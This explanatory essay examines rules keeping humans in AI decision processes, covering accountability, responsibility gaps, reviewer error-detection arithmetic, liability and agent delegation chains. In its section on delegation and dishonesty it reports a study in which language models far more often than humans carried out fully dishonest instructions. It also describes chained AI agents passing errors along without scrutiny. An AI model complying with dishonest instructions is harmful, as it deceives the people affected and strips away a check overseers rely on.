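# Minimum Human Involvement in AI Decisions: Accountability, Error Detection and Organisational Learning

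## What a minimum-involvement rule is

A minimum-involvement rule requires an organisation to keep people in at least a stated part of a decision process, even where an AI system working alone would cost less or make fewer mistakes. Supporters argue that someone must be able to answer for the decision, and that people who stop doing the work lose the ability to notice when the AI system is wrong. "Responsibility-preservation constraint" is another label for the same rule, though not an established term.

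Software development is a familiar case. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a company statement from April, reported that 75 percent of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the 2024 figure as 25 percent. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer thought the percentage worth tracking and preferred measures of productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) describe this division of labour, in which AI writes the code and a person reviews it and answers for it. An engineer has to do the work unaided if the code turns out to have a security hole, the model meets an unfamiliar kind of request, or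 the assistant is down.

AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added far longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that required judgement, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

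### Delegation and the loop

Handing a decision to software is a form of delegation. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automated decision-making as a transfer in which a human, as an agent capable of accountability, gives a subordinate thinking or deciding function to a computing system that people designed. In the ideal case, the human keeps full moral and causal responsibility for whatever the system does. This rarely happens in practice, according to the paper, partly because it is hard to reconstruct who delegated what in a complex organisation.

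The usual terms differ in when a person can act. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, as when a Google engineer approves a code change. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by default while a person monitors it and may intervene. With full automation, no one examines individual decisions before they take effect, though people may still set the goals or audit a sample of decisions a month later. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an article for IBM, counts both staff approval before the AI acts and occasional review of outcomes as ways of keeping humans in the loop. But if people only review outcomes occasionally, each decision is still fully automated when it takes effect.

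Real systems can mix these kinds of involvement. Singh and colleagues cite Waymo's driverless cars, which complete rides alone but call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. The specialist gives guidance only in cases that the software has flagged, so nobody sees the road that the software wrongly classes as clear. Google's engineers may also be moving from approving one change at a time towards supervision, since the April statement describes them "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

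A person in the loop may also have little influence over the decision. Human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. In nominal review, the person approves the decision without actually assessing it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains how meaningful involvement can turn into nominal review, using the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide on paper, while real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions.

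### Answering for a decision and catching its errors

Bonderud quotes a line from a 1979 IBM training manual: because a computer "can never be held accountable", it "must never make a management decision". The concern is answerability, meaning that a person can explain a decision, defend it and bear its consequences. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to take the premise seriously. Its example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed series of physics simulations on a high-performance computer, where the quickest option may not serve the institution. A human scientist in that position knows that the choice can affect their own future, and so acts more carefully before anything goes wrong. When an AI agent makes the same choice, any response happens around the agent rather than to it, and accountability moves away from the process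 that selected the action.

IBM's conclusion does not follow from its premise. A manager could let a computer choose and still be held accountable for the choice. Whether that is fair depends on what the manager knew and could control. When no person meets the conditions for being responsible, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Error detection is a different purpose from accountability. It requires a person only as a means of finding wrong outputs, regardless of who is responsible for the decision. An arrangement can therefore achieve either purpose without the other. If an engineer approves four hundred AI-written changes a day without reading them, the company knows who is accountable when one fails, but the approvals have caught no errors. Conversely, a pool of anonymous testers might read every change closely and flag most of the faults in a company where nobody owns the decision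 to release. Fewer errors would get through, but no one would answer to a customer harmed by one of them. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that sharing accountability across an organisation often results in no accountability.

Both purposes require competent people. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that responsibility needs "trained bearers", people and institutions able to answer for what delegated systems do. An engineer who never reads the code can accept blame for a fault but cannot explain it. On this view, a hospital or court that adopts AI also has to maintain the competence of its people.

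### The long-run claim

The worry that automation erodes this capacity goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated process. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has been monitoring the process may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to retrieve without frequent use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, which operators on manual control might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build. A takeover demands more skill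 than ordinary running because something has usually already gone wrong.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem arises when the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough. The human then has no clear basis for overruling it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

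Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" proposes a small minimum-involvement rule as one remedy. Operators would run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator instead. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training because daily work no longer gives operators that experience. The paper draws on studies of skill, memory and attention and does not follow any workforce over time. It explains how operators could lose skill without practice but does not measure how much they lose.

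In its present form the claim is that full automation degrades error detection and organisational learning over time. That bundles together three claims, which call for different evidence:

1. Individuals lose skill. Their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task when the AI is absent, falls below what it was before.
2. Organisations stop learning. They no longer produce new experts or improve their methods from experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.
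3. Errors go unnoticed for longer. More time passes between a machine's mistake and its discovery, or people never discover it.

Any of these can be true without the others. Skilled people miss errors when their attention lapses, as happened in the vigilance studies. A company whose staff have lost the skill may still find errors quickly if it has a working automatic alarm. If veterans keep their skills through practice but the company trains no juniors, the loss appears only when the veterans retire.

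### Measuring whether people catch errors

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, sorts a reviewer's judgements into four outcomes. The reviewer can flag a wrong output (a hit) or pass it (a miss), and can flag a correct output (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Both rates are needed to assess a reviewer, because someone who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100 percent and someone who approves everything has a false-alarm rate of zero.

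The sensitivity index, d′, combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For a reviewer with 91.1 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms, the two values are about 1.347 and −1.645, and the difference between them, d′, is about 2.99. A reviewer who flagged 5 percent of outputs at random would also have 5 percent hits, so d′ would be zero. Under the usual assumptions, d′ measures ability separately from strictness. If the first reviewer became more reluctant to object and false alarms fell to 1 percent, hits would fall to about 75 percent with d′ unchanged.

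Even an able reviewer finds less as the machine improves. This is what the same reviewer would do with 10,000 outputs at two AI error rates:

| AI error rate | Errors | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 182 | 18 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that, if checking costs and the consequences of an error stay fixed, the immediate benefit of checking falls as AI becomes more reliable. A manager looking at the lower row of the table has good reason to cut the review. But the table holds d′ constant, whereas the long-run claim is that d′ falls once people stop doing the work.

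Overall skill is an imperfect guide to how well someone catches a machine's errors. In one example from *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, people with two different learning histories have the same 68 percent unaided accuracy but different coverage of the AI's failures, which reverses which workflow is better. This partly weakens Bainbridge's "impossible task" argument, because a monitor who is worse than the machine on average can still be useful if the two make mistakes on different cases.

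### Why the rule is a constraint and not a cost

Choosing the cheaper option does not by itself guarantee a minimum level of human involvement, even if the cost comparison includes the value of that involvement. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows why. Its model divides a task among human and AI agents in shares that sum to one. Each agent has a risk-adjusted cost, C + λR, where C is the direct cost, R is the risk and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. For AI, R covers reliability, compliance and reputation. The total cost is the sum of each agent's cost multiplied by its share. Because this sum is linear in the shares, the cheapest agent gets the whole task. A mixture can be optimal only if agents tie or if a further requirement, such as a minimum human share, restricts the choice. If every human costs more than some available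 AI agent, people get exactly the required share.

Suppose a unit of work costs 10 when a human does it and 2 when AI does. If humans do a share h of the work, the total cost is 10h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 8h. Full automation costs 2, and requiring a human share of 0.1 raises the total to 2.8, which is 40 percent more. Adding a surcharge to the AI's cost for lost accountability and lost skill could not single out that share. The cheapest choice would be to give AI the whole task if the surcharge were below 8 and people the whole task if it were above 8, while at exactly 8 every division would cost the same.

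Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends on costs being linear, and that the best allocation can be a mixture when they are not. The loss of human skill may well be nonlinear, if a little regular practice protects most of it. A fixed minimum is for organisations that don't know how much skill a given amount of practice protects, and so can't work out the best human share directly.

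In the example, the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 0.8 of loss that the figures 10 and 2 omit. That is a demanding test because risk-adjusted costs already include AI failures, legal exposure and bad publicity, so a supporter of the rule who cites these is counting them twice. The figures could still miss harm to outsiders for which the organisation never pays, as well as declining skill. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, once an AI-only allocation is optimal, one remains optimal as AI costs fall, but they hold human costs fixed, and eroding skill would make competent human work more expensive. The risk estimate itself can also be wrong. The paper suggests measuring AI risk from reliability assessments, audit findings and compliance incidents, but those records omit errors that nobody notices, so an organisation that is getting worse at detection may see its measured AI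 risk fall.

As AI gets cheaper, the rule's extra cost rises sharply as a percentage of the cost of full automation, but only slightly in absolute terms. If the AI cost fell from 2 to 0.5, the total under the same rule would be 1.45, nearly three times the cost of full automation, but the extra cost would rise only from 0.8 to 0.95. The extra cost can never exceed 1, which is a tenth of the human cost.

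The same money can also buy different kinds of involvement. In the model, a human share of 0.1 means that people do a tenth of the work. Google's engineers instead approve all of the AI's code, and that arrangement would cost the same 0.8 if reviewing a piece of work took 8 percent of the effort of doing it. With review, a named person approves every decision and has a chance to catch each error. Doing the work gives people the practice that Bainbridge thought they lose when they become monitors. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* argues that preserving a capability is worth more when it is expensive to reacquire, hard to substitute, or especially useful when the AI fails. The paper also accepts that delegating more can be better when it frees people to acquire more valuable expertise.

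## How human involvement keeps someone answerable

The responsibility argument for a minimum-involvement rule starts from the idea that people can be fairly blamed for harm only if they had enough knowledge and control. If AI leaves nobody with enough of both, there may be nobody responsible for the harm. The proposed remedy is to keep a person involved who has the necessary knowledge and control.

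### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), set out the version of the argument that later writers respond to. People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives based on them. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets these conditions. It describes what the device will do in normal use, so the operator can predict those results and takes responsibility for them, while the manufacturer is responsible for anything outside the description. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

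Matthias argued that no manual can settle who is responsible for what a learning machine does. In one example, a lift system in an office tower adapts to traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own settings since installation and engineers cannot read a neural network's stored knowledge as they would a list of rules. The delay was also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

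Matthias rejected human checking as a solution for software that identifies lung cancer cells. The software was meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist, and if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need it. This objection is decisive where a machine exists because experts are missing, but much weaker at a bank or software company that could pay for checkers and prefers not to. Matthias also noted that supervision fails when the machine has information the operator lacks, or works too fast to follow.

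Part of the 2004 argument is out of date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that large language models do not readily support continual learning. A company can therefore test the same version it will use, which restores some of the predictability that the lift's manufacturer lacked. However, the model's inner workings are still as hard to read as before, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include.

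### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but they have different conditions. A person is morally responsible when blame or praise would be fair, which requires knowledge and control. Legal liability sometimes requires much less. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) observes that strict liability needs only a fairly simple form of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A law that assigned criminal guilt without these would be unfair, and courts would struggle to enforce it.

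*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, by Loi and Spielkamp, calls the duty to explain a decision "answerability". Answerability requires one party to be able and willing to give the reasons for the decision, and another to be entitled to ask for them. The paper counts it as one element of accountability, along with responsibility and exposure to sanctions, which can include legal punishment, public blame or lost business.

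Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a freelance translator who could easily have repaid it. The law could make the bank pay compensation even if nobody there had been careless. A clerk who had no power over the refusal could still explain it. And a manager who knew the system misjudged freelancers could deserve blame even if the translator had no legal claim. A moral responsibility gap can therefore exist even when there is a full legal remedy and a good explanation.

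Software may even make decisions easier to explain. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque because stress, fear and faulty memory shape them, while an AI-enabled system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. The comparison is fair, but investigators can use such a record to hold a commander to account only if the commander could have decided differently. The record also does not show which input was decisive, which is often the hardest thing to establish with a neural network.

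### Tracking and tracing in a loan refusal

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a definition that engineers could design for. A person can be in the loop without real influence, so they proposed two other necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets this requirement if it would have behaved differently had a relevant reason or fact been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It therefore mistook a husky in snow for a wolf.

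Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The idea extends a common judgement about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but whose responsibility traces back to their earlier choice to drink.

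In the loan example, suppose the bank means to refuse only applicants who are unlikely to repay, and the system refused the translator because the translator's income arrives at irregular intervals. The bank could test tracking by resubmitting the application with the same yearly income, debts and savings, but with equal monthly payments. If the system now approves the loan, the timing of the payments decided the case. The bank would then need to check whether irregular payments really make default more likely among people with similar savings. If they don't, the system is relying on an irrelevant feature, as in the snow example. The system must also follow changes in the bank's reasons. If the bank decides that a gap in earnings for parental leave should no longer count against applicants, the system must stop refusing them on that ground.

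Tracing could fail even if a loan officer signed every refusal. The developer might know that the training data contained few freelancers but assume that loan officers will catch any bad refusals. The loan officer might know that customers will blame the person who signed but believe the score works equally well for everyone. Each would then have half the understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap.

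A head of lending could close the gap without examining a single application. They would only need to have seen the error rates for freelancers, accepted that their job carries responsibility for them, and approved the system for that use. This is awkward for a rule that requires a person in every decision, because the philosophical account most often cited in support of human control allows people to exercise it before individual decisions are made. But the account sets a high standard for whoever exercises that control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that military commanders could meet it in current conditions, since they would have to weigh a weapon's accuracy, its compliance with the laws of war, its vulnerability to hacking and the training of its operators, among other things.

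Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons it must respond to, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. If a bank deliberately built a system that excluded freelancers, both of their conditions could hold, and the translator would know whom to blame.

### How delegation defeats accountability

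Loi and Spielkamp's paper on public administrations examines cases where a person is present and accountability still fails. They call these cases imperfect delegation, meaning that the person no longer fully controls what the machine does on their behalf. Their main example is a human resources employee who uses software to rate job applicants. The employee is poorly trained and does not know that the software is unsuitable for some positions. Management encourages its use in every case, and the workload leaves no time to assess candidates independently.

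One problem is that several people share responsibility. The employee would have relied on the software less with different training, incentives or deadlines, so the managers who set them are partly responsible. If the software treats a candidate unfairly, it is unclear who should be sanctioned. Punishing the employee would be easy but would not affect the people whose choices produced the result.

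Induced acceptance occurs when people rely on a system that serves someone else's goals because refusing it would mean giving up too much. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a person whose friends all use one social network. The company designed it to maximise time on screen, but the person would prefer to spend some of that time outdoors with the same friends. The employee is in a similar position if management requires the software.

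Acceptance through ignorance occurs when people go along with a system they would not use in that situation if they understood it. In one of the paper's examples, a dating-app user joins an experiment without understanding the consent form. The app deliberately supplies the match it rates worst, and the user finds a partner for the first time. The result is good, but the user did not control it in any meaningful sense. The human resources employee has the same problem when a rejected candidate asks for reasons. The employee can truthfully reply that the rating seemed the fairest and most accurate method available, but no reasonable candidate should be satisfied with that answer, because the software was unreliable for that position.

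Induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance both damage answerability, even when the person giving the explanation is honest. Answerability also suffers if the candidate may question the employee but not the manager who imposed the software or the company that built it. Adding a second reviewer with the same training and deadlines would not solve these problems. One recommendation in the 16 sets of guidelines that Loi and Spielkamp analysed is a continuous chain of responsibility covering every role in a system's design and use. Their paper also describes auditors who have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, backed by someone with the power to impose sanctions.

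Loi and Spielkamp add an argument that would hold even if the AI made better decisions. If a software company's chief executive had sounder ethical and economic principles than the government and secretly built them into the government's software, citizens would be better off but would no longer be governing themselves. On this view, officials owe citizens an account of public decisions whether or not giving one improves the results. The argument applies to public bodies but not, for example, to banks, whose customers do not govern them. It requires officials to understand and answer for the principles in the software, which they could do without reviewing every case.

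### Whether there is a gap to fill

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no gap in responsibility, because moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can extend to new technologies. The argument has some merit, since people already hold dog owners and employers responsible for conduct that neither chose in detail. But a flexible practice can also wrongly assign responsibility to whoever happens to be nearest when something goes wrong.

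Other philosophers reply that deployers have more control than Matthias allowed. They say a person controls an outcome if it would occur whenever they gave a certain order, and would not occur if they did not. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol controls whether anyone in the area faces the risk of attack, but not which target it attacks, because in similar circumstances it might have attacked another or none. Likewise, the bank chose to expose creditworthy applicants to some chance of refusal, although it did not choose to refuse the translator.

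Matthias considered statistical knowledge and rejected it as an answer because good average performance does not rule out individual errors. That seems too strict, because people often deserve blame for taking risks even when they could not have predicted who would be harmed. On this view, the bank is responsible for imposing the risk, and the translator can reasonably ask why it tolerated so many wrongful refusals. The translator can also ask why this particular application failed. The bank cannot answer that by pointing to its decision, months earlier, to deploy the system, so someone has to be able to look at the case. That supports human review when an applicant objects, which may be far less review than a rule covering every decision would require.

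John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some are welcome. Some choices force people to sacrifice one serious moral claim to another, and they bear the burden of responsibility whichever way they choose. Handing such a choice to a machine could relieve them of that burden. Deciding which of two equally sick patients receives an organ might qualify. The translator's refusal would not, because it was a mistake and a better alternative was available.

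### Liability without a reviewer

If the aim is only to have someone answer for harm, the law could make the company pay for it. This rule, known as strict liability, requires no reviewer or proof of fault, and it gives the company a reason to prevent errors by whatever method works best. Matthias himself noted that societies already use taxation and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

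Liability is a good substitute for required human involvement only when victims can easily notice errors and claim compensation. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year and owes each of them $3,000, for a total of $600,000. Human review would cost $400,000 and prevent 80 percent of the wrongful refusals. This would save the bank $480,000, so it would pay for review without any rule. If only one victim in ten noticed the error and claimed, review would save $48,000 and the bank would drop it.

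Payment also provides only part of accountability. A company can compensate people without explaining anything and treat the payments as a cost of business. A person wrongly accused of benefit fraud may want the accusation withdrawn and explained, as well as the money. Rules on disclosure and appeal could require that explanation, but someone in the company would still have to understand the system well enough to give it.

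### When the reviewer takes the blame

Requiring human involvement can itself cause injustice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, and the media coverage that followed. In each case, human operators were held responsible even though they had limited control. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises the idea as the nearest human operator absorbing the blame while the technological system keeps its reputation.

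Elish's cases show how this happens, though a handful of famous accidents cannot establish how often. A carelessly written rule would have the same serious problem, because a company could comply by hiring reviewers who lack the time or information to change anything, and then blame them when a decision goes wrong. The designers and managers would face less scrutiny than if the process had been openly and fully automated.

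Tracing offers some protection because it looks at how the operator came to be in that position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check beforehand whether a cockpit system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers also have a duty to make that check possible. If the pilot has made reasonable checks and the system still prevents the right response, responsibility passes back to the designers or the people who maintained the aircraft.

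An experiment on malpractice cases against radiologists suggests that outsiders judge reviewers more harshly because of AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what an AI system had found in the same scan.

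| What the radiologist missed | Sided with the patient when the AI missed it too | Sided with the patient when the AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms. These were written scenarios, not trials, and covered only abnormalities that the radiologist had missed. Still, a radiologist who expected real jurors to react this way would have a reason to go along with the AI's findings even when they looked wrong. A hospital that keeps radiologists for their independent judgement would then get less of that judgement.

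### Whether accountable people check more

Supporters of a minimum-involvement rule often assume that people examine a decision more carefully when they must answer for it. Psychologists have tested this assumption in studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that it did not flag (an error of omission).

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a benefit among people who felt accountable, in a series of studies on two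 populations.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Trying to make some of the pilots more accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because professionals already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. The researchers later found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That comparison was not randomised, so careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

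Judging by the student results, telling reviewers that they are accountable may help if they had not thought of the task that way. Given the pilot results, though, organisations can't rely on it to change how experienced professionals work. The design of the software may matter too. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings warned that decision aids, especially in the military, could weaken users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. If that is right, a reviewer could be formally accountable while feeling that the computer made the decision.

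### Delegation and dishonesty

A well-meaning reviewer may be blamed unfairly, but delegation may also attract people who want to benefit from wrongdoing without explicitly ordering it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*. In their main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make more money by lying.

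About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. When participants had to write explicit rules for what the machine should report, about 75 percent were honest. When they could only set a general goal, on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, 12 to 16 percent were honest. The general goal let people profit from a lie without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

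The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked the human agents. But the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

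The stakes were small and the game had no obvious victim, so the percentages are weak evidence about fraud in a company. The difference between explicit rules and general goals is more informative, because only the way people gave instructions changed. It suggests that a minimum-involvement rule should cover the start of a process as well as the end. A sales manager who tells an AI agent to maximise renewals can later deny having wanted it to mislead customers. This is harder to deny if the manager had to specify what the agent could tell customers. A human assistant might have refused to mislead them, and full automation removes that check.

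### Chains of AI agents

Vague instructions become harder to trace when one AI agent passes work to another. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), argues that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility without removing it. Delegation to an AI agent is legitimate only if the user has authorised it, its scope is limited, and the user can follow, contest and reverse what the agent does. Users must also keep the practical ability to supervise the agent. Default settings or a broad consent form do not count as authorisation.

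Long chains of delegation make all of these conditions harder to meet. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI assistant to find a cheaper business loan. The assistant engages a broker's agent, which engages another agent to collect the documents. That last agent enters the wrong income on an application. The owner could hardly have audited an agent they did not know existed. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, borrows the management term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down without any of them questioning it.

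The paper's basic rule is that liability follows the contracts. The owner's assistant would hold the broker's agent liable for the wrong figure, and the broker's agent would seek recourse from the agent that entered it. None could escape liability by blaming a subcontractor. The owner might still have to pursue a loss through many links, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human for fresh authority. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom would let investigators reconstruct the chain afterwards.

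In the example, a firebreak could sit just before the broker's agent submits the application. If the agent assumes liability, the owner can recover the loss from one party. In practice, the payment would have to come from a company or insurer backing the agent, or from money deposited in advance, because software with no assets cannot pay. If the agent halts, the owner sees the application and has a chance to notice that the income is wrong.

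Assumed liability secures compensation, but nobody has reviewed the decision, and perhaps nobody can explain it. Asking a person for fresh authority can give them real control if the requests contain enough information and do not come too often. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive constant requests may start approving them by habit, and that people added to a chain only to absorb liability become moral crumple zones. They suggest letting routine steps proceed and requiring a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is high. They also want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

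Firebreaks are a design proposal, and the paper reports no trial of them. Companies free to choose would probably assume liability whenever insurance cost less than waiting for a person. A minimum-involvement rule could remove that option for selected steps. The shop owner might let the agents compare lenders and gather documents under assumed liability, but the rule would require them to stop before signing a loan agreement.

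## How well people catch machine errors

A reviewer who can overrule an AI system will correct some of its errors and spoil some of its correct decisions. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions and 1 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer with a 60 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate corrects 60 of the 100 errors but also overturns 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The review therefore increases the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 535.

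### The break-even condition

Let e be the AI's error rate, H the reviewer's hit rate and F the reviewer's false-alarm rate. The reviewer corrects a share eH of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − e)F. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only when eH is greater than (1 − e)F. Dividing both sides by H(1 − e) gives the break-even condition:

F/H < e/(1 − e)

For the reviewer in the example, F/H is about 0.083. With an AI error rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is about 0.010, so the reviewer's ratio is eight times too high. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the ratio is 83 times too high.

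| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review | False-alarm rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | about 500 | about 504 | 0.06% |

Objecting less often would not help this reviewer much, because the reviewer would also catch fewer errors. With a d′ of about 1.90 and a 1 percent error rate, a reviewer using the best possible threshold for objecting would catch about seven of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and overturn about four correct decisions, for a net reduction of only about three errors.

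The two kinds of mistake often do different amounts of harm. Multiplying the right-hand side by the harm of a missed error divided by the harm of a wrongly overturned decision accounts for this. The original reviewer then breaks even at a 1 percent error rate if a missed error is 8.25 times as harmful, and at 0.1 percent if it is about 83 times as harmful. A hospital might well consider missing a fatal overdose more than 83 times as bad as delaying a correct prescription, but a bank making small loans probably would not consider a bad loan that much worse than a wrongful refusal. Organisations can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged decisions to a second person before reversing them.

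### Information the machine lacks

The hit rate depends partly on what the reviewer knows that the AI does not. A loan officer who reads the same application and credit file as the AI is likely to be misled by the same missing facts, so the officer's review adds little. An officer who telephones the applicant, a freelance translator, and learns of a signed two-year contract has information the AI lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may also make similar mistakes in research, because they draw on the same publications and data or share the field's usual assumptions.

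An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows how much the task matters. People saw an AI prediction and then made the final decision, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI in each task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, report these results for two of the tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
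|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People made the AI's decisions worse on hotel reviews, but on bird images people and the AI together did better than either alone. That is possible only if they often failed on different images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not test why the results differed between the two tasks.

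### Average results across experiments

The bird result is unusual. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare results across different tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

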